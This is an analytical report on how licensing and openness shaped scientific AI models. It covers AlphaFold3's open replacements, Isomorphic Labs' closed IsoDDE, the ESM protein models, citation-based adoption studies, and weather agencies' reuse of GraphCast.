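AlphaFold2's weights also began with a non-commercial licence, but DeepMind dropped the non-commercial restriction about six months after the release. Google DeepMind's *Releases* lists the change under version 2.1.2 and notes that the weights stayed the same. *Merge branch 'deepmind:main' into main*, Alvarez's record of edits to the software, shows the old and new wording side by side. The same edit replaces a file of weights dated 27 October 2021 with one dated 19 January 2022. Developers of the molecular viewer ChimeraX noted that the next version, 2.2.0, came out on 10 March. DeepMind therefore almost certainly changed the licence in January 2022.

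In this case the terms changed while the model stayed the same, which did not happen with AlphaFold3. The change also affected companies much more than universities, so universities are a natural comparison group. Nobody seems to have studied it.

A study could compare how often companies and universities named an AlphaFold model when they deposited structures before and after January 2022, but it would be difficult. The restricted period lasted only six months, and few people had learned to use the model by then. Companies could already use the structures in the AlphaFold Database, so the end of the restriction mattered mainly to those who wanted to run the model on their own proteins or on combinations of proteins. A company's lawyers might also have taken months to notice the change.

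The relicensing makes one result from the AlphaFold2 studies harder to interpret. Mohnen and Gans found that companies deposited far more follow-up structures of well-predicted proteins from 2022 onwards. Their "after" period begins in the same month as the new licence, so the predictions, the licence or both could have caused the rise. Monthly data might separate the two effects.

### Six replacements

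Within a month of the AlphaFold3 paper, Callaway (2024) reported in *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?* that several researchers were working on their own fully accessible versions.

| Model | Developer and first release | Terms | Accuracy compared with AlphaFold3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu, August 2024 | Non-commercial | Similar in Baidu's own tests |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, September 2024 | Non-commercial download at first, plus a website that companies could use; later any use | 77% against 76% on a test of placing drug-like molecules |
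| Protenix | ByteDance, by November 2024 | Non-commercial at first; later any use | Similar in ByteDance's own tests |
| Boltz-1 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), November 2024 | Any use | Similar in MIT's own tests |
| Boltz-2 | MIT and the drug company Recursion, June 2025 | Any use | Similar for structures; also predicts how strongly a molecule binds, which AlphaFold3 does not |
| OpenFold3 | A consortium led by AlQuraishi, October 2025 | Any use | Close, with some differences remaining |

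A smaller company, Ligo Biosciences, released an unrestricted version even before Boltz-1, but with limited capabilities, according to CBIRT, a bioinformatics site.

The accuracy figures come mostly from the developers, who choose which tests to report. Chai-1's apparent one-point lead could easily be due to chance. The test uses 428 structures and counts a prediction as a success if it places the molecule within 2 ångströms of its position in the experimental structure. With a success rate of about 76%, the standard error is about two percentage points.

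People who know the models well are more cautious. Stephanie Wankowicz, a structural biologist who helped write the letter to *Nature*, told Science News that earlier copies came close to AlphaFold3 but were "not super precise" (*The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*). Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, attributed the gap to small technical settings that DeepMind's researchers know but never wrote down. A published method can therefore be detailed enough to copy but still omit settings that affect how well the model performs.

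Boltz-2 is the most interesting of the six because it goes beyond AlphaFold3 by predicting how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, as well as where. Chemists want to know this because a drug that binds weakly usually needs a higher dose. Physical simulations can estimate binding strength but take many hours of computing for each molecule. Boltz-2's developers reported that it approached the simulations' accuracy and ran about 1,000 times faster. They released the weights and code for any use, so a company can run the model on secret molecules on its own computers.

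Drug companies have a similar reason to support OpenFold3. Only about 2% of the public structures used to train AlphaFold3 and OpenFold3 include a drug-like molecule, according to Apheris, the firm that runs the companies' federated training project. Each of the five companies that first joined planned to train on 4,000 to 8,000 private structures, which would give the shared model about 20,000 examples. They could not have done this with AlphaFold3 because they are not allowed to have its weights. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* describes the big drug companies as supporters of open models.

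### Six months and a few million dollars

Academics waited 187 days after the AlphaFold3 paper for a version they could download. Companies waited 193 days for a comparable model they could run themselves, Boltz-1, which MIT released on 17 November 2024. Those willing to send their molecules to another company could use Chai-1 through its website after about four months.

Boltz-1 came out six days after DeepMind released AlphaFold3's code, so its developers must have done nearly all the work without it. DeepMind's restrictions on companies therefore gave Isomorphic Labs roughly half a year without a freely downloadable competitor. The advantage has lasted longer if AlphaFold3 is still more accurate in ways that matter for drugs. Isomorphic Labs has since developed IsoDDE, which it keeps entirely private.

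The computing cost of duplicating AlphaFold3 was modest. Chai Discovery reported that it trained Chai-1 on 128 high-end processors for about 30 days, or roughly 92,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $184,000. If five groups each spent that much, the total would be a little over $900,000, excluding failed runs and experiments. Boltz-1's developers estimated that training AlphaFold3 had taken about four times as much computing time as training Boltz-1.

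Salaries probably cost more. If each of the five groups had ten people working on its model for six months, at $300,000 per person per year including overheads, the total would be $7.5 million. These staffing figures are guesses, but even a total several times larger would be small compared with the cost of developing one drug. The greater loss may be the work those people would otherwise have done, since few researchers can train such models.

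Not all of this spending was wasteful. Independent teams check each other's results, and they find out which parts of a method matter.

### Did the restrictions delay research or provoke it?

CBIRT credits DeepMind's reluctance to share the code with prompting innovation elsewhere. The timing fits, and the field now has several capable open models with independent owners. If one owner changes its licence or stops maintaining its software, researchers can switch to another model. If AlphaFold3 had been open, they might all have depended on DeepMind, as many did with AlphaFold2.

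Some of these models would probably have appeared even without the restrictions on AlphaFold3. RoseTTAFold's developers had published a version that handles proteins together with other molecules two months before the AlphaFold3 paper. Baidu, ByteDance and Chai Discovery also had commercial reasons to build their own models. And many developers had adapted AlphaFold2 after its open release, so restricted access isn't necessary for related models to appear.

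It is also unclear whether the restriction made the newer models better. If AlphaFold3's weights had been open, the team at MIT could have skipped Boltz-1 and started on predicting binding strength straight away. Boltz-2 came out about seven months after Boltz-1, so if the team had started when the AlphaFold3 paper was published, they might have finished in December 2024, half a year earlier than they did. This estimate is rough, because the team also had to collect and clean large amounts of binding data, which might have taken just as long with open weights.

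Researchers are now building on the replacements. Toolome's *Nucleo*, an entry in a directory of biology software, describes a 2026 RNA model from a Stanford laboratory and its partners. They built it on Protenix's version of AlphaFold3's design and trained it partly on more than 800,000 predicted RNA structures. Toolome's *OriDynamics* describes a model released in November 2026 that predicts the shapes a protein can take and can use Protenix to supply the starting structure. Both models allow commercial use, and their developers could not have distributed either one with AlphaFold3's weights. Developers are also still releasing new competitors, such as the drug-discovery model described in Toolome's *OpenDDE*, which came out in July 2026 under a permissive licence.

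These examples show that follow-on research can work around a restriction when the method is public, but they give little evidence of how much more research there would have been without the restriction. It is easier to establish that the restriction delayed research than that it stimulated it. For six months, nobody outside DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs could study AlphaFold3's weights, and only they and their partners could use the model on new drug candidates. Having several open models has benefits, but an open release might have produced many of the same benefits.

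AlphaFold3's restrictions were short-lived in practice partly because so much earlier work was open. The replacements depended on the public Protein Data Bank and the freedom to use AlphaFold2's code and predictions. They also depended on DeepMind's detailed paper about AlphaFold3, and the restrictions would probably have lasted longer if DeepMind had published no method at all.

### Why citation counts would mislead

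Comparing early citations of the main AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 papers would be a nearly meaningless way to measure the effect of the restrictions, even after adjusting for the three years between the papers.

The biggest problem with citation counts is that papers about the replacements cite AlphaFold3. In *AlphaFold 3*, the guide that accompanies the code, Google DeepMind also asks anyone who publishes findings made with the code alone to cite AlphaFold3, so researchers who never had the weights may add to its count. A popular open copy would therefore make the restricted original look more influential, which could be mistaken for evidence that restrictions do no harm.

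Other biases work in the opposite direction. AlphaFold2 had few rivals of similar accuracy, whereas AlphaFold3 soon shared its users with Chai-1, Boltz-1 and other models. Many biologists who need only the shape of a single protein also have no reason to switch from AlphaFold2.

A more useful comparison would sort the papers that cite AlphaFold3 by whether their authors ran DeepMind's model, ran a replacement or only mentioned AlphaFold3, as Trišović and colleagues did for other scientific models. If company researchers relied almost entirely on replacements while academics used both, the licence probably influenced their choice. The starting models named in Protein Data Bank deposits could provide a second check. The main AlphaFold2 studies can't be used to test this as they stand, because Hill and Stein's data on deposits end two months before the AlphaFold3 paper, and the studies that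 run into 2025 were not designed to compare the two models' terms.

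## IsoDDE and other drug-design models kept closed

Other developers replaced AlphaFold3 within months because DeepMind had published a detailed method. Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE on 10 February 2026 but has released only a set of results, and it has no plans to publish the model or the method.

### What IsoDDE predicts

IsoDDE (Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine) predicts how a small molecule sits in a protein, how strongly it binds, and where a protein has pockets that a drug could fit into. It also predicts how antibodies, which are used in many modern medicines, attach to their targets. Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* gives the main figures from the company's report.

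| Test | Measure | IsoDDE | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing molecules least like those in the training data | Success rate | 50% | AlphaFold3 23.3% |
| Antibodies and their targets | Highly accurate predictions | 39% | AlphaFold3 17%, Boltz-2 2% |
| Binding strength, FEP+ 4 test | Correlation with experiments | 0.85 | Physical simulation 0.78 |
| Binding strength, OpenFE test | Correlation with experiments | 0.73 | Physical simulation 0.72 |
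| Binding strength, CASP16 test | Correlation with experiments | 0.75 | Next best 0.65 |
| Finding pockets | Score from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | P2Rank, an open program, 0.51 |
| Finding pockets that open only when a molecule binds | Score from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | P2Rank 0.10 |

The first result impressed outside scientists most. AlphaFold3 often fails when a molecule and its pocket are unlike anything in its training data, which is a serious weakness for a company that wants new kinds of drug. Mohammed AlQuraishi of OpenFold told Scientific American that this is "the really hard problem". James Fraser, a bioengineer at the University of California, San Francisco, told Endpoints News that such results had "seemed far beyond other groups".

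Some of the other gains are smaller than they look. On the OpenFE test, IsoDDE and the simulations are practically tied, although IsoDDE is much faster and doesn't need an experimental structure. CASP16 was a blind test for its 2024 entrants, but the answers were known by the time Isomorphic Labs reported its score. The company also advertises a 19.8-fold improvement over Boltz-2 on antibodies, but the ratio is that large mainly because Boltz-2 almost never succeeded.

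Isomorphic Labs gives the example of cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. For 15 years, chemists knew of one main drug pocket on it, where thalidomide binds. Experimenters recently found a second, hidden pocket, and IsoDDE located both from the protein's sequence alone. But the company chose this example after the discovery, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand.

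Isomorphic Labs has said very little about how it got these results. Michael Schaarschmidt, its director of machine learning, credited "a combination of everything", including real changes to the model's design. Outsiders don't know which models the engine contains. The licence listed for Isomorphic Labs' *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026) lets anyone copy and adapt the report, including its graphs, but other scientists can't run the engine to produce new results.

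The secrecy also leaves scientific questions open. *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, a post by the researcher who blogs as amorehead, points out that Isomorphic Labs gave no results for DNA or RNA. A central idea behind AlphaFold3 was that a model learns better from all kinds of molecules together. If IsoDDE improved because its developers dropped DNA and RNA from the training data, that idea may be wrong. Isomorphic Labs presumably knows the answer, but everyone else would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

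### Why outsiders can't check the results

To test a model fairly, its developers have to keep the test cases, and anything very similar, out of the training data. Otherwise the model may do well by memorising answers. Pat Walters, a longtime computational drug researcher, told Endpoints News that test data leaks into training data very easily in models that predict binding strength. Isomorphic Labs did not describe how it separated the two, so he found IsoDDE's performance "tough to gauge".

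A rough calculation shows how much overlap it would take to produce the first result in the table. Suppose IsoDDE were no better than AlphaFold3 on unfamiliar cases, with a success rate of 23.3%, but got 90% right when its training data contained a close match. If a share *s* of the test cases had a close match, it would score

23.3 × (1 − s) + 90 × s

This reaches 50 when *s* is 0.4, so four in ten of the hardest cases would need a close match in the training data. That share is high for a benchmark designed to avoid such matches, so overlap probably doesn't explain the whole gain, but it could explain part of it. With 10% overlap, a model no better than AlphaFold3 would score about 30%.

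Pandit, Koodli and colleagues (2026), in *STORM*, point out that Isomorphic Labs gives a cut-off date for its training data but doesn't say what the data contain. A cut-off date works well for the Protein Data Bank, where every structure has a public release date, but less well for private data, because a drug company may have solved a structure years before anyone published a similar one.

Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, noted that Isomorphic Labs had tried to access other companies' private structures, and that nobody outside Isomorphic knows how much such data contributed. Schaarschmidt said Isomorphic uses public data, synthetic data and sources that it tries to license. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his team is still making gains with public data.

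Pandit and colleagues' own model, STORM, predicts binding strength from simple descriptions of the protein and the molecule, without using three-dimensional structures. After training on about 1.7 million published measurements, it did better than Boltz-2 on one of four tests and about as well on the other three. This result shows how much a developer can achieve with data alone, so a company with a larger private collection of measurements might beat Boltz-2 without a better algorithm. For this reason, Pandit and colleagues left IsoDDE out of their comparison and used Boltz-2, which anyone can run.

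Boltz-2 has open weights, but its developers have not released their exact training records for binding strength, and a review on PREreview criticised them for not separating training and test data in a principled way. An audit of 51 drug-discovery datasets found leakage and other flaws that can change which algorithm seems best, according to Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards*. Because the weights are open, though, anyone can test Boltz-2 on molecules that chemists measured after its release, which cannot have been in its training data.

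Isomorphic Labs could allow the same kind of test without releasing the model, either by running predictions for outsiders through a website or by entering a future CASP contest.

### The commercial case for secrecy

Several other companies also keep their best models private. Endpoints News names Chai Discovery's Chai-2, Nabla Bio's JAM and Iambic's NeuralPLexer3. Chai Discovery had made the earlier Chai-1 free for any use, so it has become less open, whereas DeepMind made AlphaFold2 more open over time.

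Isomorphic Labs makes its money from medicines, and its May announcement of a funding round describes "proprietary AI and data" as the core of its approach (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Developing a medicine is expensive and most candidates fail, so the drugs that succeed have to cover the cost of those that don't. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives approximate success rates of 70% for the first phase of human trials, 33% for the second and 25 to 30% for the third. These rates imply that only about one drug in sixteen gets through all three phases (0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 ≈ 0.06).

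Investors and partner companies want an advantage over rivals in return for sharing the risk of drug development. If keeping a model closed brings in the money needed to turn its predictions into medicines, patients may benefit more than they would from the extra papers academic biologists could write with an open model.

This is a serious argument, but it supports exclusive rights to the medicine more clearly than secrecy about the model, since a company can patent a drug it found with an open model. Isomorphic Labs could reply that a patent protects a molecule only once somebody has found it, and that rivals with the same model would be searching for the same molecules at the same time. Such competition matters less if Lowe and Hill are right that drug discovery has other serious bottlenecks.

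Building the model also takes only a small part of the money. By December 2025, OpenFold had used about $17 million in donated computing, according to Understanding AI, and 37 members share the cost. Drug companies can therefore fund an open model together and still compete over the medicines they make with it.

Secrecy may also have held back research on binding strength. Claus Wilke, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Understanding AI that researchers in this area had long kept their code private, hoping to make money from it, and that this had delayed progress "for decades". His view is hard to test because no one knows how the research would have gone if the code had been public.

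### Funding, partners and trials

Isomorphic Labs raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026, for a total of $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). By comparison, the company Corso leads to develop the open Boltz models launched in January 2026 with $28 million.

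Most of this difference probably has little to do with secrecy. Isomorphic Labs pays for its own drug programmes, while Boltz sells software and services. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also backs Isomorphic Labs, and Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, leads it. A fairer comparison would be between Isomorphic Labs and a drug developer of similar size that publishes its models, but there is no obvious example.

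The partnerships are somewhat better evidence that the technology works, because drug companies can examine it in private. Novartis expanded its collaboration in February 2025 and Johnson & Johnson agreed to one in January 2026, according to a list of announcements from Isomorphic Labs. TrustList's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5 billion Series C* reports another with MSD in November. The deals could be worth billions, but drug partnerships usually pay most of their advertised value only if the drug candidates succeed.

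As of mid-November 2026, Isomorphic Labs had not announced a drug in human trials. In July 2025 its president at the time, Colin Murdoch, told Fortune (2025) that the company was preparing for them. Hassabis had said they would begin by the end of 2025, but he later told Endpoints News that he had misspoken and had meant that the company would choose its first candidate for preclinical work by then. At that point he expected trials by the end of 2026. In its November funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immune disease, but human trials had yet to begin.

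IsoDDE has been public for less than a year and drug development is slow, so its limited progress isn't a sign of failure. Other developers haven't got much further with AI. By October 2026, US regulators had not given full approval to any drug discovered or designed with AI. The closest is zasocitinib, and regulators expect to decide on it in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts as an AI drug, because its discoverer, Nimbus, relied partly on physical simulations. The record of open models is no clearer, as Hill and Stein found no detectable effect of AlphaFold2 on published drug tests.

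A successful drug would not be enough to show that keeping IsoDDE closed was worthwhile. That would also depend on whether Isomorphic Labs could have found and funded the drug with an open model, and on which drugs other companies might have developed with access to IsoDDE.

### A target for rivals

A closed model can still lead to research elsewhere, because rivals learn from it that a result is possible. Once one team has improved predictions for unfamiliar molecules, others can invest in the same goal with more confidence. The published scores also give them a target. Max Jaderberg, now president of Isomorphic Labs, said he hoped the report would "galvanize" other teams, and Corso called it "a new baseline to match — but also to pass".

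OpenDDE is the most direct attempt to match IsoDDE with an open model. Hua, Ma and colleagues released its code and weights in July 2026, five months after the IsoDDE report, under a licence that allows commercial use (*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*). They also released the training code, which DeepMind did not do for AlphaFold2.

Hua and colleagues write in their abstract that OpenDDE reaches "IsoDDE-level" accuracy, but later in the paper they mention a remaining gap. The published scores support the more modest description. On the antibody part of FoldBench, a public test, Isomorphic Labs reported success rates of 47.9% for AlphaFold3 and 75.6% for IsoDDE, while Hua and colleagues reported 70.0% for OpenDDE. If both teams ran the test the same way, OpenDDE has closed about four-fifths of the gap between AlphaFold3 and IsoDDE (22.1 / 27.7 ≈ 0.80).

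On 164 newly released structures of antibodies with their targets, OpenDDE's success rate was 66%, against about 50% for the best of the other open models. The rate rose to 80% when Hua and colleagues counted the prediction that best matched the experimental structure in each case, rather than the one the model ranked first. Better ranking alone could therefore improve results substantially, and any group can now work on it.

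OpenDDE matches IsoDDE much less closely on small molecules, which include the drugs in most ordinary pills. Hua and colleagues focused on how proteins bind to each other and do not claim that the model is good at placing small molecules or ranking them by binding strength. Their early analyses suggested that success at one of these tasks is a poor predictor of success at the other.

Training took about 414,000 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $830,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour, so catching up on antibodies wasn't very expensive despite the secrecy. But because of the secrecy, Hua and colleagues can't tell which differences between the two models come from design, data or computing power.

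It is unclear how much IsoDDE contributed to OpenDDE. Hua and colleagues plot their progress against IsoDDE's score, so it clearly influenced their goal. But they built on the open models Protenix and OpenFold3 and on public training data, and without those, knowing that better predictions were possible would have been much less useful. They might also have built a similar model without IsoDDE, since AlphaFold3's weakness on antibodies was well known.

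### Three sets of terms for the ESM models

The ESM models, which are language models for proteins, began as an open project, became partly restricted, and are now open again. Alex Rives led the work throughout. During training, the developers hide some of the amino acids in a sequence and the model learns to fill them in, which requires it to pick up patterns in how proteins fold and work.

| Developer | Models | Terms |
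|---|---|---|
| Meta, until 2023 | ESM-2 and ESMFold | Any use, including commercial |
| EvolutionaryScale, 2024 | ESM3 | Smallest version for non-commercial use, larger ones only through the company's service |
| EvolutionaryScale, 2024 | ESM Cambrian | Smallest version for commercial use too, middle version non-commercial, largest through hosted services |
| Biohub, May 2026 | ESMC, ESMFold2 and ESM Atlas | Free to researchers everywhere |

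After leaving Meta, Rives co-founded the start-up EvolutionaryScale. He is now head of science at Biohub, a biomedical institute that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan created. Biohub (2026) calls the three new releases "freely available", which doesn't necessarily mean that companies may use them in products. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes ESMFold2 as "fully open source", which normally includes commercial use.

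ESMC is a language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences, and ESMFold2 uses it to predict protein structures. The ESM Atlas contains 1.1 billion predicted structures, over 800 million more than the AlphaFold Database had at the time. Many are of proteins from microbes in soil and seawater that nobody has studied in detail. Christine Orengo, a computational biologist at University College London, said scientists still need to evaluate the predictions. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University wanted to know how well ESMFold2 handles unusual proteins, because his team had found that the first ESMFold was weak on them.

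Biohub's researchers also used ESMFold2 to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immune disease. In laboratory tests, 36 to 88% of the small proteins bound, depending on the target, as did 15 to 29% of the antibody-based designs. A non-profit institute can therefore test and publish the kind of model that companies now tend to keep private, at least for the early stages of drug design.

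Other researchers began using ESMFold2 quickly. Hua and colleagues followed part of its recipe for training data within two months, and *Pyrite* (2026) compares its authors' private model with ESMFold2, Boltz-2 and Protenix. So a group that keeps its own model closed still benefits from open ones. But these are isolated examples, and no published count shows whether use of the ESM models declined under EvolutionaryScale's terms or recovered under Biohub's.

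Such a count would be hard to interpret anyway, because the models improved each time the terms changed. The two smaller ESM Cambrian models would be a better test. EvolutionaryScale released them together, but companies could use only the smaller one commercially. If companies chose the smaller model much more often than universities did, the licence would be the most likely reason.

The release terms seem to have depended more on who was paying than on the science. Meta did not need to sell protein models, EvolutionaryScale had investors who expected a return, and Biohub has a philanthropic funder. Open release of expensive models may therefore continue even if most companies stop, but it will depend on a few funders.

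### The end of the AlphaFold team

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold. Over the previous year, DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors, and nearly a quarter had left the company, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team*. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for the AI company Anthropic in June, and two other core researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reported that others moved to Isomorphic Labs or to DeepMind's work on enzymes, genomics, nuclear fusion and its general-purpose Gemini models.

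Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind said the company had spent nine years on "grand challenges" but that its strategy had "evolved". It now wants to build general systems that assist scientists, instead of giving each problem its own team. A spokesperson told Randolph that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier.

John Moult, a co-founder of the CASP contest, was not surprised. He said DeepMind had chosen a problem on which it could measure success clearly, and "they did it". He did not think the whole field was finished, because researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them. Scientists outside DeepMind can work on these problems without the original team, since they have AlphaFold2's weights and several open models that perform about as well as AlphaFold3.

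AlphaFold's public database and prediction server are still running. DeepMind could close the server at any time, but laboratories would keep the copies of AlphaFold2 they have downloaded and adapted. If Isomorphic Labs changed its strategy in a similar way, its staff would take some of their knowledge to other employers, but outside scientists would have no copy of IsoDDE to build on.

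## Weather, materials and other fields: which models scientists reuse

Researchers in other fields also choose between models they can download and models they can use only through the owner's service. Surveys of published papers show which they choose, but not what they would have done if the release terms had been different.

### Half a million papers

Trišović and colleagues found that citation counts greatly overstate how many papers use a model. They also compared open and closed models. They listed 1,629 foundation models released by 2024 and collected 522,248 papers that cite them. Using a language model and about three sentences of text per citation, they classified whether each paper only mentioned the cited model, used it as it was, or customised it through further training. They counted a paper as adopting a model if at least one of its citations showed use or customisation.

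This rule tends to overstate adoption in papers that cite a model many times. In a hand-checked sample, the classifier misclassified 4.6% of background mentions as use or customisation. If such errors are independent, a paper with ten background mentions and no real use has about a 38% chance of being miscounted (1 − 0.954¹⁰ ≈ 0.38). Trišović and colleagues estimated these errors and adjusted their totals to 60,500 papers that used a foundation model in 2023 and 20,700 that customised one.

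Under one definition, a model is open if anyone can download and modify its weights, and closed if outsiders can reach it only through the developer's service. The definition has no condition about commercial use, so a model with a non-commercial licence can count as open.

| Measure | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adopted models since 2019 | 78% | At most 22% |
| Adoptions that involve customisation | 40% | 18% |
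| Yearly growth in use, 2020 to 2023 | 24% | 423% |
| Yearly growth in customisation, 2020 to 2023 | 19% | 181% |

The 78% partly reflects which models were available, so it does not by itself show a strong preference for open models. Developers released the weights of 48% of the listed models, offered another 8.6% only as a service, and kept 26% private. The terms of the rest are unknown. Open models therefore made up about 85% of those that outsiders could definitely use (48 / 56.6). Scientists choosing from these at random would have picked open models slightly more often than real scientists did. Real choices are not random, since a few popular models account for much of the use.

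Open models also differ from closed ones in age, size and purpose. In most fields, scientists use models that are three to six years old on average. In 2024 nearly three-quarters of the models they adopted had fewer than a billion weights, while about three-quarters of the models developers were building had more. Image-recognition models make up 62% of all use, and many are small enough to run on a laboratory's own computer at almost no cost. The closed models behind the recent growth are mostly very large language models, which few laboratories could run even if they had the weights. A biologist may therefore choose an old image model because it is cheap to run, familiar and good at sorting microscope pictures, without caring much about its licence.

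The difference in customisation has a similar problem. An image model usually needs extra training before it can recognise a particular kind of cell, whereas a large language model can often take on a new task from written instructions. Scientists would therefore probably customise image models more often than language models even if all were released on the same terms. Openness must account for some of the difference, because nobody can retrain a closed model unless its owner sells that service. Measuring how much would require comparing models of the same type, size and age released on different terms.

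The growth rates look more dramatic than they are because closed models started from almost nothing. Over three years, growth of 423% a year multiplies the use of closed models by about 143, while growth of 24% a year multiplies the use of open models by about 1.9. Suppose scientists used open models 10,000 times in 2020 and closed models 20 times. In 2023 they would use open models about 19,000 times and closed models about 2,900 times, so closed models would still account for only 13% of the total.

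### Which language models researchers choose

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) covers more recent years and only language models, for which scientists have good closed alternatives. Dunivin searched 21.3 million full-text papers for the names of language models. Some of these names have other meanings, such as "Solar", which usually refers to the sun, so Dunivin trained a classifier to recognise real references to a model. A second classifier, which was right about 89% of the time, separated use from mere mention, and a third removed statements disclosing that AI helped write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model for the research itself or studied one.

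About 60% of these papers used models from several families, often to compare them, so including an open model is weak evidence of what the authors prefer. Papers that used only one family are better evidence. Among these, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, while the share using a family with mostly open weights reached 44.0%. This open share is well below the 78% for foundation models in general, which suggests that many scientists will use a closed model when it suits their work.

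Half of the 2026 papers that chose an open-weight family used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The share using Meta's open-weight Llama models fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026. Dunivin therefore doubts that scientists are choosing open-weight models simply because they are open, and tested the idea by comparing papers with and without authors at Chinese institutions.

| Choice in 2026, adjusted for field and date | Chinese institution | No observed link to China |
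|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight model | 37.1% | 9.2% |
| Other open-weight model | 15.0% | 18.5% |

Researchers at Chinese institutions used slightly fewer non-Chinese open models, such as Llama and Mistral, than other researchers did, which suggests that they didn't especially value openness. Dunivin can't separate the effects of price, performance, language and access. Open weights may still have helped Qwen spread, because they let people run it cheaply on their own machines. The comparison also leaves out many relevant papers, because Dunivin could identify the authors' country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen. The real gap between Chinese institutions and others could therefore be larger or smaller.

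### GraphCast and the weather agencies

The surveys count adoption but don't show what scientists do with a model's weights. GraphCast, a global weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, is a well-documented example outside biology. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead. It then feeds each prediction back in as input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

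DeepMind trained GraphCast on data from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a public record of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre produced ERA5 by combining decades of measurements with a physics-based model, which fills in the places and times that nobody measured. Public institutions paid for and shared this data, as they did with the Protein Data Bank, which the company used to train AlphaFold2.

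DeepMind's original terms made GraphCast a restricted release, though people often call it open source. According to ecosyste.ms' *GraphCast*, a copy of the project's page from February 2026, the code had a permissive licence and the weights had a non-commercial one. The weights' licence also had a share-alike condition, so anyone who published an adapted version had to use the same terms. DeepMind did publish GraphCast's training code, which it had not done for AlphaFold2.

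The US weather agency, NOAA, first ran DeepMind's GraphCast weights on its own data. It then trained them further, using its own estimates of the current weather as inputs and ERA5 as the correct answers. *NOAA GraphCast Global Forecast System (GFS)*, in the Registry of Open Data on AWS, reports that this training made the forecasts significantly more accurate. It probably helped because GraphCast had learned from European data, whose errors differ slightly from those in NOAA's estimates.

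NOAA also trained a copy of GraphCast from scratch, which helps show how much DeepMind's weights mattered. Frolov, Wang and colleagues compare both versions with the agency's physics-based model in *NOAA’s Project EAGLE to Accelerate AI Weather Prediction Advances*. Both predicted the paths of Atlantic tropical cyclones better than the physics model but underestimated the storms' strength, though the version trained from scratch did so less. NOAA could apparently have managed with the published code and method, but starting from existing weights saves computing time and lets an agency try more ideas.

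NOAA began using an AI model based on GraphCast in its regular forecasting in December 2025. According to NOAA (2025), a 16-day forecast from this model needs about 0.3% of the computing that the physics model uses, although the physics model works on a finer grid. NOAA also runs 31 slightly different versions of the AI forecast to show how uncertain it is. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that combining these with 31 physics forecasts works better than using either set alone.

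The agency has since changed how the model learns. GraphCast's training penalised the squared error at each point on the map, which encourages blurry forecasts. Suppose a storm raises the wind by 40 units in one grid cell. A forecast that puts all 40 units in the neighbouring cell is wrong in both cells, for a penalty of 40² + 40² = 3,200. A forecast that puts 20 units in each cell has a penalty of 20² + 20² = 800, although it describes a much weaker storm. The model therefore learns to forecast weaker, more spread-out storms, especially several days ahead, when their exact position is uncertain.

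NOAA replaced this penalty with one based on spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns on a globe. The new penalty can assess large and small weather patterns separately instead of comparing forecasts cell by cell. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) credits this and other training changes with better forecasts of storm strength and less blurring. The notice dates the new penalty to the July 2026 upgrade, but NOAA's *Change Log* dates it to the first operational version. Either way, NOAA could not have made this change if DeepMind had only sold forecasts.

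Canada's weather agency built its model, GEML, with DeepMind's GraphCast code but trained the weights from scratch, first on ERA5 and then on European and Canadian weather analyses. In a hybrid system now in regular use, GEML guides the large weather patterns and a traditional physics model fills in local detail (Environment and Climate Change Canada, 2026). The agency reports that an experimental version of this system added about half a day of useful forecasting at day seven. Separovic lists another version of GEML with a modified penalty, which the Canadian team designed to reduce the kind of blurring NOAA had found.

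Whether an agency started from DeepMind's weights affected the terms on which it could share its own.

| Adapted model | Starting point | Terms for the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| NOAA's experimental GraphCast, version 2 | DeepMind's weights | Non-commercial, share-alike |
| Canadian GraphCast adaptation for 2019–2021 | DeepMind's weights | Non-commercial, share-alike |
| Canada's GEML 1.0 | Trained from scratch | Commercial use allowed |

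The second row comes from csubich's *graphcast_finetune_2019_2021* and the third from Environment and Climate Change Canada's *GEML 1.0*. NOAA put its experimental forecasts in the public domain, so a company could sell a service based on them, but the non-commercial condition prevented it from selling one that ran NOAA's adapted weights.

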